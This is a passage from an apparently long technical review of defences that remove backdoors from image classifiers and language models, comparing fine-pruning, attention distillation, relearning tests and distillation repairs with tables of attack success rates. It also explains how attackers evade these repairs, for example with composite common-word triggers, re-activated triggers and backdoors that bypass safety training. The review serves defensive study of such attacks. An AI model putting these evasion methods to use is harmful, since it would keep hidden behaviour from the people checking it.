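| Network and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning |
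|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never did worse than fine-tuning, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The face results don't fit very well with the explanation that backdoors use only neurons that are silent on clean inputs. Fine-tuning should have left such a backdoor intact, but it completely removed the sunglasses backdoor. Some of that backdoor's neurons probably responded weakly to clean faces too.

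Liu and colleagues thought attackers might still get around fine-pruning. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and an attacker might find weights from which clean training settles into a nearby solution that still has the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* later did something similar, replacing a share of the weights with random values before distilling.

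### Matching attention maps

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) start with a backdoored network and 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), which they assume is clean. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these images and use it as the teacher. They then train the original backdoored network, the student, on the same images to predict the correct labels and match the teacher's attention maps.

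An attention map is a summary of where in the image a layer responds. (It has nothing to do with the attention layers in language models.) At a given layer, the activations form several channels, each of them a grid of numbers. The attention operator squares the activations and adds them up over the channels i:

A(h, w) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(h, w)²

Here Fᵢ(h, w) is the activation of channel i at row h and column w. Squaring gives extra weight to the strongest responses. The map is then divided by its length ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that only the pattern matters and not the overall strength. With T for the teacher and S for the student, the attention loss at one layer is

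‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

The total loss is the cross-entropy with the correct labels plus β times the sum of the attention losses at three depths in the network.

This example uses a layer with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid. The second and third columns of the table show the student's activations, and the teacher's unnormalised map is given.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Student's map | Normalised | Teacher's map | Normalised |
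|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 |

The student's map has length √(1 + 16 + 0 + 64) = 9, and so does the teacher's. The normalised maps differ by 0.78 in two places, so the loss is √(0.78² + 0.78²), or about 1.10. Training will weaken the student's response at the bottom right and strengthen it at the top left. Swapping the student's two channels would not change the map or the loss, so the student can match the teacher with different channels.

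This freedom seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues instead matched the raw activations of every channel, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor was 98.4%, compared with 3.8% for attention maps. Ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher reached 17.2%, so matching raw activations was worse than not distilling. This is perhaps because the teacher's activations on clean images are still close to those of the backdoored network it came from, so matching them channel by channel would keep the student near its starting point.

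Li and colleagues also argue that attention maps give backdoor neurons a gradient even when clean images don't activate them. With the squared operator, this can be true only of neurons that still respond slightly to those images, because the derivative of the map with respect to Fᵢ is 2Fᵢ, which is zero when the channel's activation is zero.

### The results of 2021

Li and colleagues compared four repairs on six attacks. The triggers were a small checkerboard (BadNets), a small square computed from the network (Trojan), faint noise over the whole image (Blend), a checkerboard on distorted images that keep their correct labels (clean-label), a wave pattern (SIG) and a reflection (Refool). All the networks used the same small architecture. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a path of models between two copies of the backdoored network and picks one partway along.

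| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Refool | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 7.2% |

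Neural attention distillation (NAD) reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, slightly less than the other three methods. With 1% of the training data instead of 5%, NAD left an average attack success rate of 35.9% and reduced accuracy by 4.7 points. With 20%, the attack success rate was almost zero.

Fine-pruning did far worse than in its original tests. Li and colleagues think this is because their network has few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so clean and backdoor behaviour share most of them. That layer has 64 channels, compared with 256 in the corresponding layer of the 2018 speech recogniser.

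Li and colleagues gave NAD an advantage by choosing a different β for each attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack was used and can't measure the ASR without the trigger. They also propose raising β until accuracy on clean data falls below an acceptable level, which requires knowing neither the attack nor the ASR. But β has to be in the right range. At 50,000, the repaired network lost more than half its accuracy. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that a large β badly damaged accuracy and a small one failed to remove the Blend backdoor. Other tasks may need quite different values. To apply NAD to forecasting models, *TimeGuard* (2026) tried multiplying the default β by factors from 0.1 to 1,000.

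### How a student can end up cleaner than its teacher

The teacher in NAD is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37.4%, but the students averaged 7.2%. For the clean-label attack, ASR was 75.1% after fine-tuning and 9.2% after NAD.

As with fresh students, training on clean images doesn't reward the student for copying whatever is left of the teacher's backdoor. But this doesn't explain why the student loses the backdoor it already has.

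More training on clean data isn't the explanation either, since Li and colleagues found that repeating ordinary fine-tuning brought no further improvement. They also tried other pairs of teacher and student:

- With the backdoored network as the teacher and the fine-tuned copy as the student, the ASR fell only slightly.
- With the fine-tuned copy in both roles, it fell drastically.
- With a teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data, it fell by more than 80% on average, but accuracy suffered.

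The teacher therefore has to differ from the backdoored network, but it doesn't have to be a good classifier. Five teachers of various architectures, trained from scratch on the clean 5%, had accuracies of 61% to 65%. Their students reached 75% to 79%, and a BadNets backdoor that had worked every time now worked on fewer than 5% of images.

The course of training suggests how this might happen. In one BadNets test, the student's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 47.3% in the first pass through the data, and its ASR fell to 1.4%. By the fifth pass, accuracy had recovered to 81.6%, while the ASR was still only 4.2%. The attention loss apparently disrupts much of what the network has learned, including the backdoor. Training on clean data with correct labels then restores the ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. On this account, the teacher mainly provides a different target that forces the student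 to change. One could test this by disrupting the network equally strongly without a teacher, for example with random noise, and then fine-tuning it.

A student can also train for too long. After 20 passes instead of the usual 10, it began to resemble its partly cleaned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once validation accuracy stops improving. Repeating the whole procedure five times didn't help, and sometimes raised the ASR by about two points.

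However, the teacher can't be too similar to the backdoored network. *TARE* (2026) counts a network as cleared if a repair brings its ASR down to 5%. In the paper's first tests, NAD cleared none of 14 networks, because the learning rate used to fine-tune the teacher had left the backdoor intact. With a teacher that had lost the backdoor, NAD cleared 13 of the 14. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether the teacher still has the backdoor.

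Li and colleagues also tested an attack meant to evade NAD. It puts the trigger in the middle of the image, where the object usually is, so that a response to the trigger hardly changes the attention map. With the trigger at full strength, the ASR was 90.8% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after NAD. But this attacker only moves the trigger. In a stronger test, the attacker would train the backdoored network so that the backdoor survives in its attention maps or in the copy that the defender fine-tunes.

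### Later tests of the same methods

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, extended NAD. Their method, ARGD, also matches the relations between layers. It resizes the attention maps of layers i and j to the same dimensions and computes the distance between them,

E(i, j) = ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖

then penalises the squared difference between the teacher's E(i, j) and the student's for every pair of layers. Another term compares each of the student's layers with all of the teacher's, with weights that are learned during training.

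On the same six types of attack, with the same architecture and share of clean data, the average ASR was 2.4% for ARGD, 5.7% for NAD and 6.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. ARGD also kept about one percentage point more accuracy than the other two. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in ASR of up to 94.85% compared with NAD, is the relative reduction for the Blend attack, where the ASR was 2.33% with NAD and 0.12% with ARGD.

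More surprisingly, fine-tuning was nearly as good as NAD here, whereas in 2021 it had left an ASR five times as high. Xia and colleagues don't explain the difference. Small choices in how researchers plant a backdoor or run the fine-tuning evidently matter as much as the choice of repair. *TARE* provides more direct evidence. Fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings left an average ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench's own backdoored networks and 36.9% in those built for *TARE*.

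One such choice is how many training images the attacker poisons. Wu and colleagues varied the share from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defence, poisoning more images generally gave a higher ASR. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD, the ASR first rose with the share of poisoned images and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was. At 10%, fine-tuning had more errors to correct and so changed the network more. Li and colleagues had poisoned between 5% and 10% of the images, and an attacker who poisons fewer could be harder to defend against.

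More recent attacks also defeat the early methods. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, repaired CIFAR-10 networks with BackdoorBench's version of NAD. NAD lowered the ASR to below 6% for four of seven attacks but left it at 47.6%, 70.8% and 75.5% for the other three, which all spread a faint trigger over the whole image. One of these three was Blend, for which the ASR reported in 2021 was 4.0%.

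Fine-pruning has worked less well. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses a different trigger for each image, and its ASR stayed near 100% until pruning had removed nearly all of the layer's 512 channels, by which point accuracy had also collapsed. *TARE* first reported that fine-pruning the last layer removed the backdoor from 18 of 32 networks. After its authors corrected errors in their code, the figure was zero, however many neurons they pruned.

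All these repairs need clean images like those the network was trained on. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that images from other sources made leading methods much less effective. The figures from 2018 and 2021 are therefore best read as early results under favourable conditions, and they don't predict how well the same methods would remove an unfamiliar backdoor.

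Several newer repairs look for the backdoor in other ways. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* changes a network's neurons slightly, in the way that does the most damage. Backdoored networks then tend to predict the target class even on clean images, so the method prunes the neurons most sensitive to these changes rather than the least active ones. Feature shift tuning (FST), as *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes it, replaces the final classification layer with a new one and fine-tunes the network so that its features move away from their backdoored state. The i-BAU method searches for perturbations that change the network's output and trains the network to ignore them, much like the self-retrospection step in Hong and colleagues' defence.

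### Changing the trigger after a repair

A low ASR after a repair shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of the backdoor, and a slightly different trigger could activate it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by searching for one faint pattern that, when added to the trigger, makes the repaired network predict the target class. No pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. They considered three attackers. The first has the repaired network's weights, and the second can only query it, up to 10,000 times per image. The third has no access to it and uses other repaired networks as stand-ins, with a different limit on the size of the change. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks.

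| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights | Altered trigger, queries | Altered trigger, stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

SAU is another method that trains the network to resist perturbations.

The same search also works on clean networks. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the weights succeeded 85.0% of the time on networks that had never had a backdoor and 93.9% of the time on repaired ones. With queries alone, the figures were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the altered triggers' success on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that a backdoor survived. As with ADBA, the pattern may fool any network trained for the task. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, are better evidence of a surviving backdoor,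 because the attacker with the weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure the remaining backdoor directly. They identify the neurons most affected by the trigger and compare their activations on triggered images between networks. If S(R, B) is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network, and S(C, B) the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

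[S(R, B) − S(C, B)] / [1 − S(C, B)]

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. A layer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, would score 0.6. The coefficient stayed high after most repairs, and was especially high for FST, even though FST's ASR was only 2.4%. This makes sense if replacing the final layer disconnects the backdoor without removing it.

However, a repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights and the clean one presumably doesn't, so the repaired and backdoored networks might have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Applying the same measure to neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the coefficient comes from the inherited weights.

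### Relearning the backdoor

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a different test, with a clean network as a clearer control. They trained repaired networks for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. If the repair had really removed the backdoor, the repaired network should relearn it no faster than a clean network learns it for the first time.

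The clean networks kept a low ASR, but the repaired ones quickly regained the backdoor. Average ASR rose to about 82% in networks repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with FST, two of the best repairs by ordinary measures. Min and colleagues didn't test fine-pruning or NAD.

This attacker must be able to train the repaired network, which is plausible if the owner later fine-tunes it on outside data. Min and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves the network unchanged. They retrained a copy until the backdoor returned, then trained a small generator to alter each image so that the repaired network gives the same output as the retrained copy. This raised the ASR on triggered images by 66 points on average. Their first version also worked on clean networks, so they added a penalty to prevent this. The final version had little effect on clean networks, so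 its success is stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than the success of the altered triggers. Against repairs the attacker had not prepared for, the average ASR was 32.1%.

One repair, exact purification, did withstand the relearning test. In this method, the defender knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. For one type of CIFAR-10 network, this left an average ASR of 1.3%, which rose to only 2.2% after the test.

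To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of each repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. After ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% by the time the backdoored network's share was little more than half. After exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until that share exceeded 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, at a point where a little training can restore the backdoor.

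The paper's own defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to push the network further from the backdoored one. At each step, it computes the gradient some distance back towards the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses that gradient to update the current weights. PAM doesn't need the true trigger, but it does need an estimate from a separate trigger-search method. After the relearning test, the average ASR was 4.6% for the same type of CIFAR-10 network and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, where one attack reached 14.3%. Compared with its level before the repair, clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and about five on Tiny ImageNet.

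*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested PAM on vision transformers and found that it resists relearning of BadNets but not of Refool, SIG or another attack called Narcissus. With the paper's own method, BI-BAU, the average ASR after relearning was 12.5%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that fine-pruning also failed a test of this kind on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. But the comparison included no clean model, and a clean model this large might also learn a backdoor from 50 examples. The fast relearning after fine-pruning therefore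 doesn't prove that the old backdoor survived.

### Repairs that know the trigger

Once a defender has identified the trigger, the backdoored network can be its own teacher, because its behaviour on clean inputs is a good guide to how the student should behave when the trigger is present. *TMT* (2026) uses this idea to repair policies that control robots, and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that generate text by filling in masked positions.

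Both methods freeze a copy of the backdoored model as the teacher and start the student from the same weights. The teacher receives only the clean input, while the student receives it both with and without the trigger and learns to match the teacher's output each time. In the toy classifier, the student would receive a stop sign with the sticker and learn to give it the 98% probability of "stop" that the teacher gives the unmarked sign. This finally provides a gradient for the sticker weight. The training needs neither the correct labels used in exact purification nor the partly cleaned teacher used in NAD.

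Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee a complete repair. Li and colleagues retrained against a clean-label backdoor using the true trigger and correct labels, and the ASR was still 25.2%, although Min and colleagues reduced it to 0.5% for the same kind of attack. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that fine-tuning a network to ignore the original trigger, once recovered, failed to remove backdoors whose trigger is different for every image. The paper also examines alternative triggers, which are patterns other than the planted one that activate the same backdoor. A network that has learned to ignore the attacker's trigger may still respond to these.

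## Distillation defences for language models

A trigger in text can be a writing style or sentence structure as well as a word, so it is often harder to find than a patch on an image. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues criticise existing defences for language models because many cover only a narrow range of triggers. Several defences use distillation, and they differ mainly in which model teaches which. That choice determines what the defender must already have and which triggers the defence is likely to miss.

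### A small clean teacher for a large student

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so developers often adapt them with methods such as LoRA. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, point out that a backdoor can survive this. Their defence, W2SDefense, starts by training all the weights of a small model, such as BERT or GPT-2, on clean data for the task. The small model then teaches the backdoored one, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters and trains only its added weights. The student's loss is

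α L(label) + β L(output) + γ L(feature)

where α, β and γ are weights. The label loss is the cross-entropy with the correct labels, the output loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and the feature loss is the distance between their internal representations of the text. BERT represents a text with fewer numbers than a 7B model does, so the defender has to convert the representations to the same size before comparing them.

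The defender needs a trustworthy small model and clean labelled examples, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger, so in principle the method could work against triggers that are common words or writing styles as well as rare words. But like NAD, it trains only on clean examples, so it can only disrupt the backdoor as a side effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested the defence against triggers based on rare words, a fixed sentence or a sentence structure, and report that it removed backdoors without harming performance. It was weaker against the sentence-structure trigger on AG's News, a news-topic classification task, and against a backdoor that uses the prompt itself as the trigger. The method also suits classification better than chat. BERT can supply probabilities for "positive" and "negative" but can't write a chat model's answers, and GPT-2 writes far worse than the student it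 would have to teach.

### The backdoored model as its own teacher

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, use the backdoored classifier as the teacher and a copy of it as the student. The student should imitate the teacher on clean text and move away from it on poisoned text, so the defender needs examples of both. They assume that the defender has the poisoned training set, without knowing which examples are poisoned, and a few hundred examples known to be clean. The procedure for finding poisoned examples is as follows:

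1. Make another copy of the backdoored classifier and give the clean examples wrong labels.
2. Train the copy on the wrong labels, with an extra loss that keeps its outputs and internal representations close to the original's.
3. Run the copy and the original on the training set.
4. Treat an example as poisoned if the two models still agree on it.

The wrong labels ruin the copy's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but its response to the trigger should mostly survive because none of the clean examples contains the trigger. Yoshida and Fujino's method for finding poisoned images does the opposite, flagging those on which two models disagree.

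With T for the original, C for the copy and K for the number of classes, the disagreement on an example is

e(x) = (1/K) Σ |T(c) − C(c)|

summed over the classes c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original gives a clean review a 97% probability of being positive and the copy gives it 10%. Then e is 0.87. If a triggered review gets a 99% probability of "negative" from the original and 96% from the copy, e is 0.03. Wu and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as poisoned.

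In tests on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the procedure found every poisoned example with rare words or a fixed sentence. It missed 42% of those with a certain sentence structure and 50% of those in a poetic style, but this matters little because the repair uses only 32 poisoned examples.

False flags could matter more. In the test with the poetic style, the procedure also flagged 1.5% of clean examples. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, so if 10% were poisoned, the procedure would flag about 3,350 poisoned sentences and 900 clean ones. If only 1% were poisoned, it would flag about 335 poisoned sentences and 990 clean ones, and the repair would mostly train the student to abandon correct answers. Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on another dataset, but only between 5% and 10%.

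The repair itself uses one loss for both kinds of example:

R(x, y) = 0.3 × CE(S(x), y) + 0.7 × [KL(T(x)‖S(x)) + H(x)]

CE is the cross-entropy with the example's label y, and H is the mean squared difference between the internal representations of teacher and student. Training alternates between minimising R on the clean examples and maximising it on the poisoned ones, where y is the attacker's label. Maximising the loss is essential, since ordinary distillation on clean examples left an average ASR of 92.9%.

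The table shows the ASR of a backdoored BERT classifier on SST-2 after several defences. ONION, which doesn't use distillation, uses a separate language model to find and delete words that make a text less fluent.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | ONION | W2SDefense | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 63.1% | 49.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 72.1% | 91.7% | 55.6% | 0% |
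| Sentence structure | 95.3% | 66.2% | 90.1% | 40.1% | 2.5% |
| Poetic style | 85.1% | 55.5% | 68.9% | 27.5% | 4.9% |
| Continuation by GPT-2 | 96.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 47.3% | 93.1% | 14.2% | 3.2% |

BeDKD kept accuracy at about 90%. Its average attack success rate was 1.3% on OLID, an offensive-language dataset, and 0.8% on AG's News. It also worked on OLID when the clean examples came from another hate-speech dataset or from GPT-4o. These results cover several triggers that are not rare words, which is a strength, but Wu and colleagues tested only BERT-family classifiers.

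Their W2SDefense figures are weak evidence of how well it works in the setting it was designed for. The backdoored model was itself a BERT, so the teacher was no smaller than the student. For SST-2, the clean data also came from a different collection of film reviews. W2SDefense left an average ASR of only 3.3% on AG's News, where the clean data came from the task, so it may depend heavily on how well the clean data match the task.

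BeDKD's attack success rate of 0% is suspiciously low. The repaired models misclassified about 9% to 10% of clean sentences, so ordinary mistakes should have put a few triggered positive sentences in the negative class. These models may instead have learned to associate the trigger with the positive class. If so, an attacker could add the trigger to a negative review to make the model classify it as positive. Testing the trigger on negative reviews would show whether this happens.

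### Learning from inputs caught in use

Someone who downloads a model often doesn't get its training data, so *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples among the inputs the model receives. Its detector compares each input's internal representation with those of clean examples, using the three layers that best separate the classes. It also checks whether the representation changes mainly in one direction from layer to layer, which can indicate a trigger. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean inputs.

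The backdoored model is again the teacher, and its copy trains only LoRA weights. The loss is

λ₁ CE(S(x), y) − λ₂ KL(S(x′)‖T(x′))

where x is a clean example with label y, and x′ is a flagged one. The minus sign rewards the student for moving away from the teacher on flagged inputs.

Hu and colleagues repaired BERT, BART and 3B Llama and Qwen models on SST-2. They tested each model with four backdoors, one at a time, triggered by a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical style or a sentence structure. After repair, the ASR was at most 5.8% in all 16 cases. In five cases it was 0%, even though those models misclassified 9% to 16% of clean text, so this method may reverse backdoors too. As with BeDKD, the detector doesn't have to catch every input with a trigger. It missed 44% of the inputs with the structural trigger in BERT, yet the repaired model's ASR was 5.5%.

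In practice, a defender without poisoned data would have to wait until the attacker uses the trigger, which might be too late if the attacker needs it only once.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to evade the detector by training the backdoored model to represent poisoned texts much like clean ones. With this evasion, the ASR after the repair rose from 5.8% to 12.3% for the biblical style, from 5.5% to 8.4% for the sentence structure, and from 1.6% to 3.5% for the rare word. It stayed near zero for the fixed sentence. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only BERT, and the attacker didn't try to make the backdoor resist the unlearning.

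Wu and colleagues report no such test of BeDKD. An attacker who knew the method might train the backdoor to weaken whenever someone trains the model on wrong labels. The copy would then disagree with the original on poisoned examples too, so the defender would miss them.

### Self-distillation after finding the trigger

The self-distillation repair in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* requires knowing the trigger, so the paper's framework, UNMASK, first has to find it. Masked diffusion models begin with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill these in over many steps. They can also fill in a blank in the prompt, which helps to find the trigger. UNMASK gives each token in the prompt the score

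influence × m/(m + c)

A trigger should change the answer a great deal and fit its surroundings badly. A token's influence is the KL divergence between the model's first predictions for the answer with and without the token blanked out, averaged over the five most affected positions. The model gives the token probability c when it sees the rest of the prompt and m when the whole prompt is blank.

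As an invented example, suppose blanking out "sudo" gives an influence of 4, and c and m are both 0.0001. The score for "sudo" is then 4 × 0.5, or 2. The word "Python" in a coding request might have an influence of 1, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.099. Its score is only 0.01, because the rest of the request makes the word easy to predict.

The repair then trains the student S to match its frozen backdoored copy T, as described earlier. With x for a clean prompt and x + t for the same prompt with the recovered trigger inserted, the loss is

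KL(T(x)‖S(x + t)) + KL(T(x)‖S(x))

summed over all positions of the blank answer. The defender needs access to the model's weights and, in these tests, 512 clean prompts.

In tests on 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to clean prompts fell only from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. The highest remaining ASRs were 4% and 5%, for backdoors that bypass safety training. Because the student has a definite answer to imitate, this loss does not reward the student for reversing the backdoor.

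Finding the trigger is the less reliable step. The paper tested "please", "given" and "function" as triggers for malicious code, and the detector caught all the triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. "Given" occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions, so common words don't necessarily defeat this method. However, the attacker put each word at the front of the prompt, where it probably didn't fit the text that followed. A common word in a natural position would be easier to predict from its context, so it would get a lower score.

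Detection was perfect for most triggers of two or three words, but it caught only 61% of prompts with "beautiful butterfly gone" when the backdoor was designed to insert content. The paper didn't test the repair on these backdoors. UNMASK reports a single token, and training the student to ignore "butterfly" might not teach it to ignore the whole phrase. The same problem would arise with a semantic trigger such as female names, where the defender might recover one name out of thousands.

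The paper also tested an attacker who knows that UNMASK relies on the model's first predictions. During poisoning, this attacker penalises any difference between the first predictions with and without the trigger. Even at the weakest setting in the main comparison, the backdoor's ASR fell from 82% to 6%, so hiding from the detector nearly destroyed the attack. However, the test covered only one backdoor in one model with one training method.

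An example in the paper's appendix shows that it is at least mathematically possible for a backdoor to leave the first predictions unchanged. In the example, an answer has two tokens, each either A or B. The second token usually matches the first without the trigger and usually differs from it with the trigger. In both cases each token taken alone is equally likely to be A or B, so the first predictions are identical. The difference appears only after the model has filled in one token. UNMASK would not detect this trigger, and its repair would have nothing to correct because it compares the same first predictions.

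### Protecting a fresh student from an untrusted teacher

Fu and colleagues developed Difference Gated Distillation for developers who distil an untrusted teacher into a fresh student on-policy. It tries to remove the differences between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean prompts, which carry the backdoor, before they reach the student:

1. Find the uncommon words in a prompt and replace them with synonyms, using a language model to help check that the meaning stays the same.
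2. Let the student answer the original prompt.
3. At each position of the answer, compute the teacher's probabilities P for the original prompt and Pᴿ for the rewritten one.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold τ, train the student on Pᴿ, and otherwise on P.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Pᴿ‖M), where M = (P + Pᴿ)/2

In the earlier example with two possible first words, the trigger raises the teacher's probability of "Sure" from 5% to 95%. Replacing the trigger returns it to 5%, and the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.49. This exceeds the threshold τ of 0.0025 that Fu and colleagues set, so the student would learn from the rewritten prompt and never receive the 95% probability.

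This threshold is very strict. If a harmless synonym changes the probability of the more likely word from 95% to 91%, the divergence is about 0.003, which is enough for the supervision to be replaced. The table shows the downside of this strictness for a Llama-3.2-3B teacher and student with 2% trigger exposure. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Threshold τ | ASR | FTR | Gap | IFEval | MMLU |
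|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5 points | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 15.8 points | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 25.8 points | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 30.8 points | 78.1% | 64.3% |

At a threshold of zero, the student learns from the rewritten prompt whenever the teacher's probabilities differ at all. The student's low scores at this threshold suggest that the synonyms change more than they should. Fu and colleagues chose 0.0025 as a compromise after seeing the ASRs. A real developer wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't measure the ASR and would have to choose the threshold from the capability scores alone.

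The method was compared with four others in the same setting. Fine-mixing combines the weights of a backdoored model with those of a clean one before fine-tuning.

| Defence | ASR | FTR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
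| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

Difference Gated Distillation has by far the lowest ASR, but its gap between ASR and FTR is within one point of ONION's, a difference smaller than the reported spreads of 4 and 7 points. Without the trigger, the ONION student complied with 21.7% of harmful requests and the gated student with 5.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the 16-point difference in ASR. The gated method therefore produced a safer student, but the results don't show that it suppresses the backdoor itself better than ONION.

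### Common words and small differences

Fu and colleagues' defence looks for triggers among uncommon words, and they built their test triggers from uncommon words, so their test favours it. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could simply use the composite triggers of De Muri and colleagues, which consist of several individually common words. The rewriting step would leave the trigger words "name", "difference" and "many" in place, so P and Pᴿ would both come from a triggered prompt. If nothing else in the prompt changed, the divergence would be zero and the student would learn the backdoor as if there were no defence.

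Replacing common words as well might not be enough. In the earlier composite-trigger example, a single trigger word raises the probability of French from 0.0006% to 0.09%. The divergence is about 0.0003, roughly an eighth of the threshold, so the student would still train on the original probabilities. Yet a composite backdoor may transfer through small shifts like these. Lowering τ far enough to catch them would bring the student close to the zero-threshold case, where it scored 55.7% on IFEval.

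Semantic triggers pose a similar problem. Replacing words with synonyms preserves a prompt's meaning, so a backdoor that responds to meaning should still activate. An attacker could turn a rare-word trigger into a semantic one by training the teacher to respond to "atlas" and all its likely replacements. A poetic style or an unusual sentence structure would probably also survive a few word replacements. ONION has the same weakness. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it left ASRs of 69% to 96% for the sentence, structure, style, continuation and paraphrase triggers.

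## Using distillation to purge or to launder hidden behaviour

Purging means distilling a suspect model into a fresh student in the hope that only the wanted behaviour passes on. Laundering means using distillation to pass a property to a student through innocent-looking data, which hides the property's origin. A developer can also launder by accident, for example by distilling a teacher without knowing that it was trained on the answers to a test. Purging and laundering both depend on whether the hidden property survives distillation, so many experiments are relevant to both.

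### Further training on sleeper agents

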